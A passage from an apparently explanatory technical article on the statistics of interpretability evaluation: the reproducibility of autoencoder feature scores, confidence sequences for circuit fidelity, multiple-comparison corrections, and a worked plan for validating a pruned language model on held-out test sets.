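Wu and colleagues also explain why a circuit's faithfulness score can look very poor on single prompts. On one prompt, it was off by a factor of about 80 at some circuit sizes. Such values came mainly from prompts where the score's denominator was close to zero. They call this variation largely benign. That is fair for judging a circuit as an explanation, but an engineer should still count how many answers change, since even a small shift can reverse a close decision.

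### Stable averages and unstable features

The scores of individual features can be even less reproducible. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*) had one language model describe features of sparse autoencoders and a second model test the descriptions. For each feature, they drew ten texts at random from the 100 that activated it most, and repeated this five times. The ICC is the share of variation that comes from stable differences between features. The last column, calculated from the ICCs, shows how many draws an engineer would have to average to reach 0.75, which is usually considered good.

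| Score | What it tests | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B | Draws needed (Pythia, Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicting how strongly a feature activates | −0.02 | −0.05 | No number is enough |
| Detection | Recognizing texts that activate it | 0.18 | 0.07 | 14, 40 |
| Fuzzing | Recognizing tokens that activate it | 0.35 | 0.16 | 6, 16 |
| Purity | Whether strong activations are specific to the concept | −0.01 | −0.08 | No number is enough |

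Averages hid much of this instability. The mean detection score on Pythia, for example, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws, the overlap for simulation, detection and purity was near or below chance. For one feature, the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 even though the five descriptions were nearly identical, so checking that the descriptions agreed would not have exposed the problem.

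One proposed stability check requires an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap of at least twice the chance level. The overlap requirement is too lenient for someone choosing features to steer with. Two random sets of ten features from a pool of 239 share 0.4 features on average, so a score could meet the requirement with an average overlap of about 0.8, which is less than one shared feature between two draws of ten.

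### Checking results as they arrive

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. An engineer who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good will be wrong more often than the interval's stated error rate. Ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of a false positive to about 19%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone looks. The evaluator first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1. For a fixed number n of independent tests, a simple bound called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within

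√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one, where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this is ±0.043. To allow for checking after every test, Asiaee replaces δ with δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²). These smaller chances of error add up to δ over all possible values of n, so the probability that the interval is ever wrong is at most δ. The price is a wider interval, ±0.095 after 1,000 tests.

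A betting method gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, the evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a δ = 5% chance of ever reaching 1/δ = 20. The interval contains every m whose stake has stayed below 20.

Asiaee tested this on a 13-head circuit for the names task in GPT-2 small. Patching in the circuit's clean activations recovered 97% of the behaviour on average. The betting method took 102 tests to confirm a recovery of at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the simpler bound. However, Asiaee sets recovery values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, so a prompt on which the behaviour reverses counts the same as one with no recovery. Validating a pruned model requires a measure that distinguishes these cases,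 such as whether each answer is right.

Evaluators who search for failures need another correction, because an average over deliberately difficult prompts does not describe ordinary use. Asiaee mixes a failure-seeking sampler with the normal one and gives less weight to cases that the mixture picks more often than normal sampling would. This preserves the average under normal sampling, but in one test it took 131 samples to confirm a high score that normal sampling confirmed in 64.

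Scanning many components also creates more chances for error. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of components K. Under Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one component's average effect to within ±0.05 requires 738 tests. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, δ/K is 0.00035, and each head needs 1,732 tests. That is only 2.3 times as many per head, but the whole scan takes about 249,000 tests.

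Even a scan showing that none of 36 heads has an effect above 0.05 would not justify pruning them all, because their effects could add up to 1.8, and interactions could make the total larger. Removing all 36 and making one claim about the pruned model takes far fewer tests than the scan does.

### A plan for one pruning decision

Suppose an engineer wants to remove up to 30% of the heads and MLP blocks from a model that answers yes-or-no questions and writes short explanations. The numbers in this plan are illustrative.

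She first divides her data into three parts that do not overlap. She computes the scores on five discovery samples of 1,000 prompts each, drawn from as many sources as possible. She uses a development set of 1,000 questions to guide her choices, and doesn't look at the final test set of 2,000 questions until she has made those choices. Both question sets have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. To correct for chance, she reports how much of the model's accuracy above 50% remains. If accuracy falls from 74% to 71%, 21 of the 24 points above chance remain, or 88%.

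The size of the final test depends on the largest drop in accuracy she can accept. If her limit is 3 points, she expects a drop of 1 point and d is 0.12, she needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.12 / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 1,850

questions for an 80% chance of showing that the drop is below the limit. She uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a drop matters. With 300 questions, even a measured drop of zero would leave an upper bound of 3.3 points, so the model would fail.

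She then writes down her limits:

| Test | Requirement | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on final questions | Upper bound on the drop below 3 points | Don't release it |
| Readable answers | At least 99% | Don't release it |
| General text | Loss rises by at most 0.05, or about 5% in perplexity | Don't release it |
| Written explanations | At most 5% more errors than the intact model | Don't release it |
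| Regret in accuracy | Upper bound below 2 points against the best rival | Consider the rival instead |
| Matched controls | Better than all 19 random selections | Don't credit the score's choice within layers |

She can't find the best possible selection, so she measures regret against 19 controls, which remove the same number of components of each kind from each layer as her selection does, and against one selection made by a simple score. A large regret proves that she chose badly, but even if the regret is small, there may be a better selection that she never tried.

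Next she prunes the model by 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% with the scores from each discovery sample, which gives 25 models to test on the development set. If any of the five models at a given sparsity collapses, she rules that sparsity out. Five samples give only modest protection, because a failure that happens one time in five would still be absent from all of them 33% of the time. If 20% works and 25% fails badly, she might choose 15%, because a small change in the data could shift the sparsity at which the model collapses.

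At the chosen sparsity, she averages the five sets of scores, prunes once more and tests that model too. She does not keep components by majority vote across the samples, because if three heads are interchangeable and the five selections keep two of them twice each and the third once, the vote would delete all three. She then compares the combined selection with the rivals on the development set, and uses the final test set only for the intact model, the pruned model and the best rival.

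If the pruned model fails the matched controls but meets every other limit, she can still release it. She has no evidence, though, that selecting by score worked better than chance within each layer, so a random selection might do just as well next time.

### Trying several selectors instead

The plan tests 47 models on the development set and three on the final set, for a total of 53,000 answers, plus the off-task tests. Testing the pruned models takes most of the computing time because the scores are quick to compute. Seth and colleagues found an EAP-IG circuit in Llama-3.2-1B in 140 seconds.

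A simpler approach is to prune with eight selectors at one sparsity, keep the best model and test it once more. With the same test sizes, this takes 13,000 answers, about a quarter as many as the longer plan. It is probably the better choice for someone releasing a single model, because it tests that model directly, provided that one of the eight is a random selection matched by layer and that the winner must also pass the off-task tests. The longer plan makes sense if a team will use the same selector on many models, because it measures how often the selector fails and whether it does better than chance within layers.

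The simpler approach still needs the fresh test set. Suppose all eight pruned models are equally accurate, and any two differ in correctness on 12% of the questions. With 1,000 development questions, the winner's accuracy will look about 1.1 points too high on average, which is more than a third of the 3-point limit. If the winner fails the final test, the engineer can't try the runner-up on the same questions, because that gives her a second chance to pass by luck. She can plan for two attempts by testing each at the 2.5% level, which raises the number of questions she needs from about 1,850 to 2,350.
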